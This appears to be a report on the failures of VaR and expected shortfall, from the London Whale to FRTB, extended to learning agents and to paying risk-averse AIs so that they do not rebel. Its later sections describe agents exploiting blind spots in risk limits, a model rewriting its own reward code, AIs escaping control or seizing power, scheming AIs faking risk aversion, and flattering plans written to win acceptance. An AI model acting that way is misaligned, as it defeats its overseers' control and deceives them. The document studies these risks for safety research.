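JPMorgan, the bank that had popularized VaR, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, which pay out when borrowers default. Its Chief Investment Office in London made the trades, which were so large that one trader became known as "the London Whale". The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described what happened in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

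In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month the bank switched the office to a new VaR model, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders kept buying, and the subcommittee found that the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion over the first quarter.

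In a January 2013 report quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, the bank's own investigators described the model's chain of spreadsheets, which someone had to fill in by copying and pasting. The modeler reported to a trader, who urged him to keep pushing for the model's approval.

The investigators also found that the spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the modeler had meant to divide it by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives 10/105, or 9.5%, and the spreadsheet gives 10/210, or 4.8%. The investigators concluded that this error probably halved the estimated volatility and lowered the VaR.

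In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter, from $67 million to $129 million. The model was only one cause of the loss. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) blames poor judgment, execution and escalation of problems to senior staff. But a correct figure would have kept the office above its limit while the portfolio was still a third of its later size.

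CVaR would not have helped here. Halving every estimated price movement halves both the VaR and the CVaR of a simple position, so the same spreadsheet would have understated the risk under either measure.

### Calm data and crowded trades

A VaR estimate based on the past year's returns is low after a quiet year. Suppose daily returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1%, which gives a VaR of 2.33% at the 1% level. If the standard deviation suddenly triples, losses exceed 2.33% on about 22% of days until the estimate adjusts.

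Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that bet on small price differences between similar securities, failed in 1998 after several good years. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which investigated the failure in 1999, the fund began the year with about $4.8 billion of capital and had borrowed enough to hold assets worth more than 25 times that. When Russia defaulted in August, investors everywhere sold risky securities, and trades that had seemed unrelated lost money together. The fund lost about $1.8 billion that month. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York helped arrange a rescue in which 14 financial firms put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

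The Working Group concluded that the fund's positions turned out to be much more correlated than it had expected. This was partly because other firms held the same positions. A fund that has to sell at the same time as its imitators gets a worse price than it would expect from its past data.

Large banks had the same trouble in 2007 and 2008. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2014), economists at the Federal Reserve, found that the VaR figures of large US banks were very conservative before the crisis, but that during it losses exceeded VaR far too often and in clusters. In August 2007 Goldman Sachs's finance chief told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, the probability of even one such move is about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸, so the report is evidence of a wrong model rather than bad luck.

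Stale data is one cause of the clustering. Another is that market prices respond to risk forecasts. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) had warned in *An Academic Response to Basel II* that risk models ignore this response and treat the market like the weather, which does not change when somebody forecasts it. If volatility triples, a bank at its VaR limit must sell two-thirds of its position, and when many banks have similar models they all sell at once. Their sales push prices down and volatility up, which lowers the permitted positions again.

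Daníelsson and colleagues give two examples in which similar strategies had this effect, though neither depended on VaR rules. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days, as many firms abandoned the same bet on a rising dollar. In the crash of 1987, many institutions were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that required them to sell futures as prices fell. It had worked in calm markets but failed when they all tried to sell at once.

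A common VaR rule can make this worse by restricting the firms that would otherwise buy. Without the rule, traders who tolerate more risk buy what cautious banks sell, but under it, falling prices push these traders to their limits too, and nobody is left to buy. In simulations by Daníelsson and colleagues, VaR regulation lowered prices and liquidity and made shocks last longer. In some cases the market broke down altogether, which did not happen without the rule.

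Economists disagree about the overall effect of VaR limits. In Basak and Shapiro's model of a whole market, the limits increase volatility when prices are falling and reduce it when they are rising. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg extend that model in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* and find that volatility usually falls, as regulators intend, but that extreme losses sometimes become more likely. These theoretical results depend on assumptions about who trades and when the limits apply. In both models, though, a rule can look successful in ordinary conditions and still do harm in a crisis.

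Capital rules have a slower version of the same problem, called procyclicality. Basel II, the 2004 framework, tied the capital banks must hold against loans more closely to estimated risk (IMF, 2008). In good times few borrowers seem likely to default, so the required capital falls. Daníelsson and colleagues expected banks to lend too much in booms and too little in recessions as a result.

### What the change to expected shortfall fixed

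After the crisis, the Basel Committee first required banks to calculate an additional VaR from a period of market stress. In a larger reform, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), it then replaced VaR with expected shortfall (CVaR) in the capital formula for banks' own models. The Committee settled the standard in 2016 and revised it in 2019. The standard's 97.5% confidence level corresponds to α = 2.5% in this report.

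Replacing VaR at 1% with CVaR at 2.5% makes almost no difference when losses are normally distributed. VaR at 1% is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and CVaR at 2.5% is 2.34. The measures differ when losses are rare and large. A position that earns 3 with probability 99.1% and loses 500 with probability 0.9% has a VaR at 1% of −3 (a gain) and a CVaR at 2.5% of 178.

Regulators kept VaR for backtesting. Counting breaches is simple, needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, and avoids the dispute over whether expected shortfall can be backtested. Under the 2019 standard, a trading desk loses permission to use its own model if it has more than 12 breaches in a year at the 1% level or more than 30 at the 2.5% level. The backtest still doesn't measure how far a loss exceeds VaR, so a model can pass while badly underestimating expected shortfall, which sets the capital requirement.

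Expected shortfall accounts for losses hidden beyond the threshold, and other parts of the reform address some of the remaining failures. Banks must calibrate the measure to a stressed period, so that data from calm periods does not understate risk, and assume longer holding periods for assets that are hard to sell. Each desk must also show that its risk model explains its actual profits and losses. Such a test might have exposed the problems in JPMorgan's spreadsheet, but it would have worked equally well under VaR. Changing the measure does not prevent banks with similar models from selling at the same time.

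Expected shortfall may end up setting capital at only a few banks. FRTB lets a bank choose between its own models and a standardised approach, in which regulators prescribe the formula. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reported in September that the Bank of Montreal and UBS, both already subject to the new rules, had chosen the standardised approach.

US regulators have softened the rules to make models more attractive. Isda, a trade body, calculated that the changes cut the models' effect on capital by 59% (Bautzer, 2026, *US regulators cut FRTB’s IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*). In the UK, market-risk experts said that small differences between US and UK rules together gave US banks a stronger incentive to use models (Wilkes, 2026, *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves*).

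The European Union granted temporary relief in June 2026, but by October the relief had done little to encourage banks to use internal models (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). In early December, the European Commission was still settling permanent changes, and dealers were asking for more credit for diversification across asset classes (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*). Risk managers expected only a small increase in the use of models, even with reforms based on the US ones (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

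### An optimizer looks for the gap

The investor in Basak and Shapiro's model is more like a trained agent than a bank. The investor has one objective and one constraint and finds the exact best policy, whereas a bank has committees, habits and staff who may refuse a trade that looks bad. Training removes these obstacles because it tries many policies and keeps whatever improves the score.

An agent with a VaR limit or a chance constraint therefore has the same opportunity as the trader to satisfy a 5% limit by concentrating harm in 4% of runs. How much it can gain depends on the actions available. An investor can freely move losses between states of the market, but a delivery robot may have only a few routes and speeds, and perhaps none of them would replace frequent small harms with a rare large one.

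Engineers have already seen a related failure when limiting average harm. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests, one agent met its average safety budget but far exceeded it in its worst episodes. The agent exploited, or at least benefited from, a blind spot of the mean rather than of VaR.

Blind spots also arise from the details of a formula. In June, Wilkes (2026) reported in *US FRTB glitch could spit out negative capital charges* that the US rules gave too much credit for diversification between desks that use models and desks that use the standardised approach, so some combinations could produce a capital charge below zero. A bank's lawyers might hesitate to exploit such a mistake, and regulators can correct it once somebody points it out. An agent that minimized the charge would move toward those combinations without anyone noticing the mistake.

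### An agent can change its own risk estimate

At JPMorgan, people with an interest in a lower risk figure influenced the model that produced it. A learning agent can do something similar unintentionally when it chooses among noisy estimates. Suppose 20 policies all have a true CVaR of 100, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20. The lowest of the 20 estimates is about 63 on average, so an agent that picks the policy with the lowest estimate will typically understate its risk by more than a third, even though the critic's estimate for each policy is unbiased.

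More data on the chosen policy would correct this error, but the agent also decides where the data come from. If it overestimates the risk of a route, it avoids the route and never learns that it was wrong. If it underestimates the risk, it keeps using the route, and the estimate may stay too low until the first disaster.

Researchers have observed trained models exploiting errors in a learned score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against a learned substitute for a more reliable reward. The substitute's score kept rising, while the more reliable score rose at first and then fell. The experiment concerned rewards, but a critic's risk estimate is also a learned score, and an actor is optimized against it in the same way.

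Direct interference is rarer. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model without that training never did so in 100,000 trials. This shows that the behavior is possible after training that encourages cheating, but it gives little idea of how common it would be otherwise.

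JPMorgan's case suggests an easy precaution for engineers who replace a critic. Before they relax any limit, they can score the same policy with the old and new versions. If the new score is half the old one, the drop comes from the change of critic, not from a reduction in risk.

### Quiet periods and identical copies

An agent that estimates risk from its recent runs repeats the banks' mistake of relying on data from calm periods. Suppose it keeps its last 10,000 runs and its only disaster happened in the first. When run 10,001 arrives, the agent discards the disaster, and its CVaR estimate falls although nothing has become safer. If a designer lets the agent move faster whenever the estimate falls, it will move fastest just after discarding the disaster. Designers can easily apply the Basel remedy here by keeping the runs from bad periods in the data and giving them a fixed weight.

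The sensor test of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows a simple form of the failure. The robot went wrong when two sensors that had agreed in training stopped agreeing. Similarly, Long-Term Capital Management's positions had behaved independently until conditions changed.

Many copies of one agent resemble banks that use the same risk model. Suppose a storm warning sends one drone to an emergency landing field, where it lands safely. If the same warning sends 500 identical drones there, they may collide, even though each chose the action with the lowest CVaR in single-drone tests. The estimate from those tests was right only for a drone acting alone, because the copies change the conditions that each of them faces.

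Using different models may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The figure indicates shared weaknesses, but it is not a rate of joint accidents because the models were answering questions rather than controlling machines. A designer can measure the problem directly by simulating the whole fleet and applying the risk measure to its total harm.

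### Where banks and agents differ

Feedback in a financial crisis works through prices. Most robots do not trade, so a cautious robot does not worsen another robot's position merely by giving up a task. Feedback between them requires a shared resource, such as a landing field, a road or a power supply. Trading agents do affect one another through prices, so the warning of Daníelsson and colleagues applies to them directly.

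A bank's risk measure also sets the size of a reserve. If the bank underestimates its risk, the reserve may still absorb part of the loss, and the supervisor can demand more capital after a few breaches. An agent that uses a risk measure to choose actions usually has no reserve, and a later payment can't undo an injury. Waiting for ten breaches before tightening a limit is tolerable for daily trading losses but not for collisions.

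Banks and learning agents also differ in their incentives. Traders wanted bonuses, and managers wanted lower capital requirements. An agent has only the objective it acquired in training, so removing a bad incentive may be easier than reforming a bank's pay. But the people who build and operate agents still have deadlines and budgets, and they may welcome a new risk model that lets them launch sooner.

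Unlike bank supervisors, designers can test a proposed limit by training an agent in a simulator to defeat it, rewarding the agent for doing as much harm as possible while its score stays acceptable. Given a 5% VaR limit and the insurance-selling policy above, such an agent would soon find that it could raise the loss from 50 to 500 without changing the score. The designer would learn this before any real agent had a reason to try it.

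## Risk aversion as a safeguard in advanced AI systems

In the examples so far, the designer chose the agent's objective and applied a risk measure to the harm the agent might do. A general-purpose AI system may end up misaligned, with a goal that nobody intended, because training rewards its behavior and shapes its goals only indirectly. Whatever its goal, the system could usually advance it by escaping human control and seizing resources. One proposed safeguard is to make the AI risk-averse about its own resources, such as money and computing power, so that it prefers a likely small payment to a gamble on taking over.

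### The case for a deal

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagined an AI confined to a box. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down by humans. If it cooperates, it gets a reward. When the reward is guaranteed, the AI cooperates as long as it values the reward more than 80% as much as the universe. A risk-neutral AI would demand more than 80% of the universe, but an AI that is easy to satisfy might accept very little.

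Suppose the AI wants n copies of some genome and has no use for more. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to make n copies, it prefers a certain trillionth to a 10% chance of all of it. If n copies would fill the universe, it prefers the gamble. Salamon noted that such deals are limited because humans might not keep their promise and because a very powerful AI might be more likely to escape than to receive its reward. She thought the approach was worth investigating but not reliable enough to count on.

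In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that developers train AIs to have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over resources, and pay them real money or computing power that they can spend largely as they like. Developers would still try to give the AIs good goals, and risk aversion would be a second line of defense if that failed.

### Why $394 beats any fortune

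The utility function is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−θw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the AI finds as good as a gamble:

−(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θw)]

This is the entropic risk measure with the sign reversed, since the cost Z is the negative of wealth. At θ = 0.01, a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing is worth about $38.

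Thornley and MacAskill use θ = 0.01 in their main example. Rebellion has a 50% chance of success, which brings an arbitrarily large fortune, and failure leaves the AI with nothing. If the AI cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay it x dollars and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. Utility never exceeds 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. The AI cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

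which holds when x is above 100 ln 51, or about 393.2. An offer of $394 is therefore enough, however large the fortune. With a chance p of payment and a chance q of successful rebellion, the general threshold is (1/θ) ln(p/(p − q)).

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of payment | Payment needed, θ = 0.01 | Payment needed, θ = 0.000001 | Share of the fortune a risk-neutral AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
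| 1% | 51% | $2 | $19,800 | 2% |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | $3.9 million | 98% |
| 50% | 90% | $81 | $811,000 | 56% |
| 80% | 90% | $220 | $2.2 million | 89% |
| 95% | 90% | no sum is enough | no sum is enough | no share is enough |

If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying far more than the minimum, partly because developers may misjudge the AI's risk aversion or its trust in them, and partly because AIs may deserve fair pay. They would also pay every running copy of a model, because a copy may not care what the others receive.

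A larger θ lowers the payment needed for the AI to cooperate but makes petty theft more attractive. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At θ = 0.01 it cooperates, but above about 0.072 it steals. The range of workable values is still wide. At θ = 0.000001 the AI is almost risk-neutral about sums of $1,000, and outbidding the 50% chance of a successful rebellion takes about $1,000 a day. That may be affordable if the AI does very valuable work.

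### Why this form of risk aversion

Thornley and MacAskill give four reasons for choosing CARA. The first is that CARA utility is bounded above. Without a bound, some prize is always large enough to make the AI rebel. An AI with logarithmic utility, for example, prefers a coin flip between $1 and any amount above $250,000 to a sure $500.

The second is that the AI does not become bolder as it gets richer. Under constant relative risk aversion, which includes logarithmic utility, an agent typically risks a similar share of its wealth whether it is rich or poor, so an AI of this kind would accept larger gambles as its savings grew. CARA is translation invariant, so savings that the AI would keep whatever happens do not affect its choices. Savings that a failed rebellion would forfeit make it more cautious. With a secure $800 to lose, an AI with θ = 0.01 rebels only if its chance of success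 is above 99.97%.

The third reason is that translation invariance also makes CARA easy to reward accurately. A trainer can calculate the right choice between two gambles without knowing how much wealth the AI thinks it has, what it expects to earn later, or whether it counts the wealth of other copies as its own. With any other kind of risk aversion, the right choice would depend on those beliefs.

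Fourth, a sophisticated AI has little reason to abandon CARA on reflection. CARA is a form of expected utility, so traders cannot exploit it with the kind of trades that exploited the CVaR agent. The prospect of repeating a gamble also gives the AI no reason to accept it. Under CARA, the score of a series of independent gambles is the sum of their individual scores, so an AI that refuses each gamble also refuses the series. By contrast, an AI with constant relative risk aversion may refuse a favorable gamble once but accept a long series of them, so many copies might agree to gamble together.

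This stability is useful in a safeguard but a drawback in ordinary work. At θ = 0.01, the AI refuses a coin flip that wins $250 or loses $100. It also refuses a thousand such flips, although together they gain $75,000 on average and have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of an overall loss.

Thornley and MacAskill also reject the other alternative, rank-dependent utility, which weights each outcome by its rank from worst to best. They object that it exposes the AI to exploitation. With a linear utility function, it gives the distortion risk measures, including CVaR, which have a further problem in the rebellion example. An agent that minimizes CVaR at 5% is indifferent between rebelling and cooperating, because the worst 5% of outcomes leave it with nothing either way. A payment can change this only if the agent is more than 95% sure of receiving it. At a tail level of 60%, the agent does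 respond to payment but demands 91% of the fortune.

### Large losses

CARA utility has no lower bound. At θ = 0.01, a wealth of −$2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, so the AI would give up a near-certain fortune of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that loss. For heavy-tailed losses, the entropic score is infinite.

A test question from Dhoot and colleagues shows how extreme this risk aversion is at ordinary stakes. The model has $70,000 in the bank. Option A has a 14% chance of losing it all and an 86% chance of gaining $28,000. Option B has a 22% chance of losing it all and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. The correct answer at θ = 0.01 is A, although B gains about $665,000 more on average. An AI that followed the formula exactly would pay more than $69,000 to avoid either option. At θ = 0.000001 it would choose B, so a designer who wants sensible choices about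 such sums has to accept the higher price of cooperation.

An AI's intense fear of losses might give it a reason to take over, since controlling the world would let it prevent catastrophes. Thornley and MacAskill reply that such an AI cares almost as much about making a catastrophe less severe as about preventing it. In their example, an AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and it can spend each dollar to make one blue paperclip or prevent one red one. There is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips. A successful rebellion would prevent the catastrophe entirely.

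If the AI rebels, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If it cooperates, the chance is 20%, but in 51% of those cases it has $394 to spend, which reduces the exponential harm to about 2% of its full size. Cooperation therefore counts as 9.8% + 10.2% × 0.0194, or 9.998%, of the full harm. This is slightly less than the 10% for rebelling, so the AI cooperates.

That reply works only if the money would still be useful after the catastrophe. If the catastrophe made the payment worthless, the AI would compare 20% with 10% and rebel. The same condition also limits which instructions the AI will follow. According to Thornley and MacAskill, an AI that is 90% sure it could receive and spend its pay in a catastrophe will follow instructions that raise the risk about tenfold. For a thousandfold increase, it must be 99.9% sure.

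They therefore advise developers not to combine CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximizing human welfare. In the worst case, such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse future. They think CARA suits an AI whose main goal is to follow instructions within rules, because for that AI, causing a catastrophe would be serious disobedience.

### Training at low stakes, testing at high ones

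Developers can train an AI on small gambles, but they can't give it a real chance to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested whether risk aversion learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on choices with prizes of up to $100. They then asked it to choose between a safer option, labeled "Cooperate" in the analysis, and a riskier one with an astronomically large prize.

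| Training method | What it does | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | trains the model to imitate worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | does the same, but includes questions whose best options are equally good | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | adds a fixed signal to the model's internal calculations as it runs | 39% |

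The effect carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. They consider the results too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe. If a model had an independent 30% chance of rebelling at each of ten opportunities, it would have only a 3% chance of cooperating every time. A separate model that they trained to score answers scored risk-averse reasoning higher in 99.6% of comparisons, but recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one.

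The test questions look much like the training questions with larger numbers, so the models may have learned the question format more than a general aversion to risk. Dhoot and colleagues, who also include Thornley, tried to avoid this. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, such as a statement that extra money matters less and less to it. They then trained the model, without a description in its prompt, to respond like a frozen copy of itself that had one. The training situations were open-ended and excluded choices between two options with numerical probabilities.

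The researchers then changed the form of the test, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger piece of work or requiring the model to act through a software tool. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original question format. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question that tested its degree of risk aversion. It had learned a general tendency to play safe, not the degree of risk aversion that the formula specifies.

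Thornley and MacAskill argue that a rough tendency toward risk aversion may be enough, as long as the AI prefers the payments it is offered to the chances of takeover it actually gets. They also expect risk aversion to be quicker to teach than a complex goal such as following instructions, perhaps quick enough to take hold before a model can scheme against its training. They accept that an ambitious AI that was already scheming could fake risk aversion and rebel later. The AI's answers to hypothetical questions cannot rule this out.

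### Whether a cautious agent can do useful work

Solving hard problems often requires taking risks, which a risk-averse AI might avoid. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would be risk-averse only about its own resources, and that a suitable payment scheme could make it risk-neutral about everyone else's. Hedge funds use pay in a similar way with traders who are cautious about their own money.

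Suppose a project can earn its owner up to $1 million, and Y is the share of that maximum it actually earns. At θ = 0.01, the owner can pay the AI

−100 ln(1 − 0.9Y)

dollars. A profit of $500,000 pays about $60 and a profit of $1 million pays about $230. The AI's utility from the payment is exactly 0.9Y, so it maximizes the owner's average profit. Thornley and MacAskill propose a training method based on the same principle, in which each payment depends on the ordinary training reward. An AI that learns to earn more reward then also learns to maximize CARA utility. The method teaches nothing about risk if a run can have only two possible returns, because every AI would then simply maximize the chance of the higher one.

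Current models may not distinguish their own resources from other people's. In the tests of Dhoot and colleagues, risk aversion about the model's own money also carried over, though more weakly, to choices about lives saved and a user's money. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, a study of 50 language models, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty already makes models more risk-averse. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk, and they warn that this can suppress valuable risk-taking. A designer who adds training for risk aversion should therefore check how the model makes risky choices on other people's behalf, and not assume that the payment scheme will correct those choices.

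Work that humans cannot easily judge is a harder problem. An important example is research on aligning later AI systems, where a bad plan can look convincing. If humans would accept an honest plan 40% of the time and a flattering one 70% of the time, an AI that is paid only when its plan is accepted will write the flattering one. Risk aversion strengthens this incentive if the honest plan pays more when accepted but is less likely to be accepted.

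Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying the AI a regular wage for following instructions, with a further payment once humans can judge the work. They would also audit parts of the work in depth and have other AIs criticize it. The scheme works only if the AI thinks good work is more likely to earn the further payment than bad work is to lead to a successful takeover or undeserved pay. Once that condition holds, risk aversion reduces the payment needed to get good work, but it does not help humans recognize good work.

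Delayed payment also requires the AI to be patient. If humans can judge the work only after five years, the $394 offer must rise to about $633 for an AI with a discount rate of 10% a year, and to about $2,990 at 50%. All four models that Dhoot and colleagues trained became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. This side effect may make wages more effective, but it weakens delayed payment, the main way to pay for work that is hard to judge.

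### Agents that expect to win

No payment works once the AI thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit, which Salamon had also described. They hope to make deals with earlier, less powerful AIs, including the same AI at an earlier stage of training, and to use those AIs' work to align later ones. Developers could also learn an AI's real goals by paying it, letting it spend the money on whatever it wants, and watching what it buys.

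An early risk-averse AI might accept payment under a deal and wait until a takeover is more likely to succeed. A risk-neutral AI might instead attempt a takeover too soon and fail, which would give the world a much clearer warning than a confession in a laboratory, but relying on that warning means accepting a real chance that the attempt succeeds. The better argument against deals is that a company may respond to a confession by retraining the model until it stops confessing, which could teach it to conceal its goals.

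Outsiders could also try to buy the AI's help. CARA helps prevent this because an outsider whom the AI trusts less than its developer cannot make up for that with a larger offer. If the AI thinks its developer has a 51% chance of paying $394, it refuses an outsider's offer that has a 50% chance of being paid, however large the payment.

Threats are more worrying than bribes. At θ = 0.01, the AI would pay about $619 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2,000. If it cares only about its own money and cannot go into debt, it can lose no more than it has. But if it cares about something that an enemy could damage without limit, even an implausible threat may outweigh its wages. The developer then has to make sure that giving in does not look like the safer choice to the AI.

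### Whose attitude to risk

An AI that acts for someone could copy that person's attitude to risk, or its developer could choose one for all users. Copying respects the user's wishes when the user bears the losses, as with their own savings. It is harder to defend when the losses fall on others, because a reckless user's agent would take risks that those people never accepted. Copying also requires good data on the user's attitude to risk, and people's choices in hypothetical lotteries often predict their actual behavior poorly.

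Researchers are making language models' risk preferences easier to adjust. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) presents a framework for adapting these preferences to different users. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model whose risk aversion an operator can change during use. An earlier method minimized CVaR at a fixed level and needed a new model for each level.

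Users should be able to adjust how much risk an AI takes in their own affairs, within limits that protect other people. The AI's aversion to risking its own resources, which Thornley and MacAskill propose as a safeguard against rebellion, should not be adjustable in this way, because anyone who could lower it could also switch off that protection.

Developers' published rules address caution mainly by specifying what a model may do. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds as ways to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes. OpenAI separately explains that agents should fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior the company wants its general-access models to have, and the company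 uses it in training. In its summary, Anthropic puts being "broadly safe" first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development.

A model could follow all of these rules and still prefer a 50% chance of $101 to a sure $50, so the rules do not determine its attitude to risk. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that companies write risk aversion about resources into such documents and test whether models comply. The text would have to specify the AI's own resources, or a model might be just as cautious with its user's money and in decisions about saving lives.
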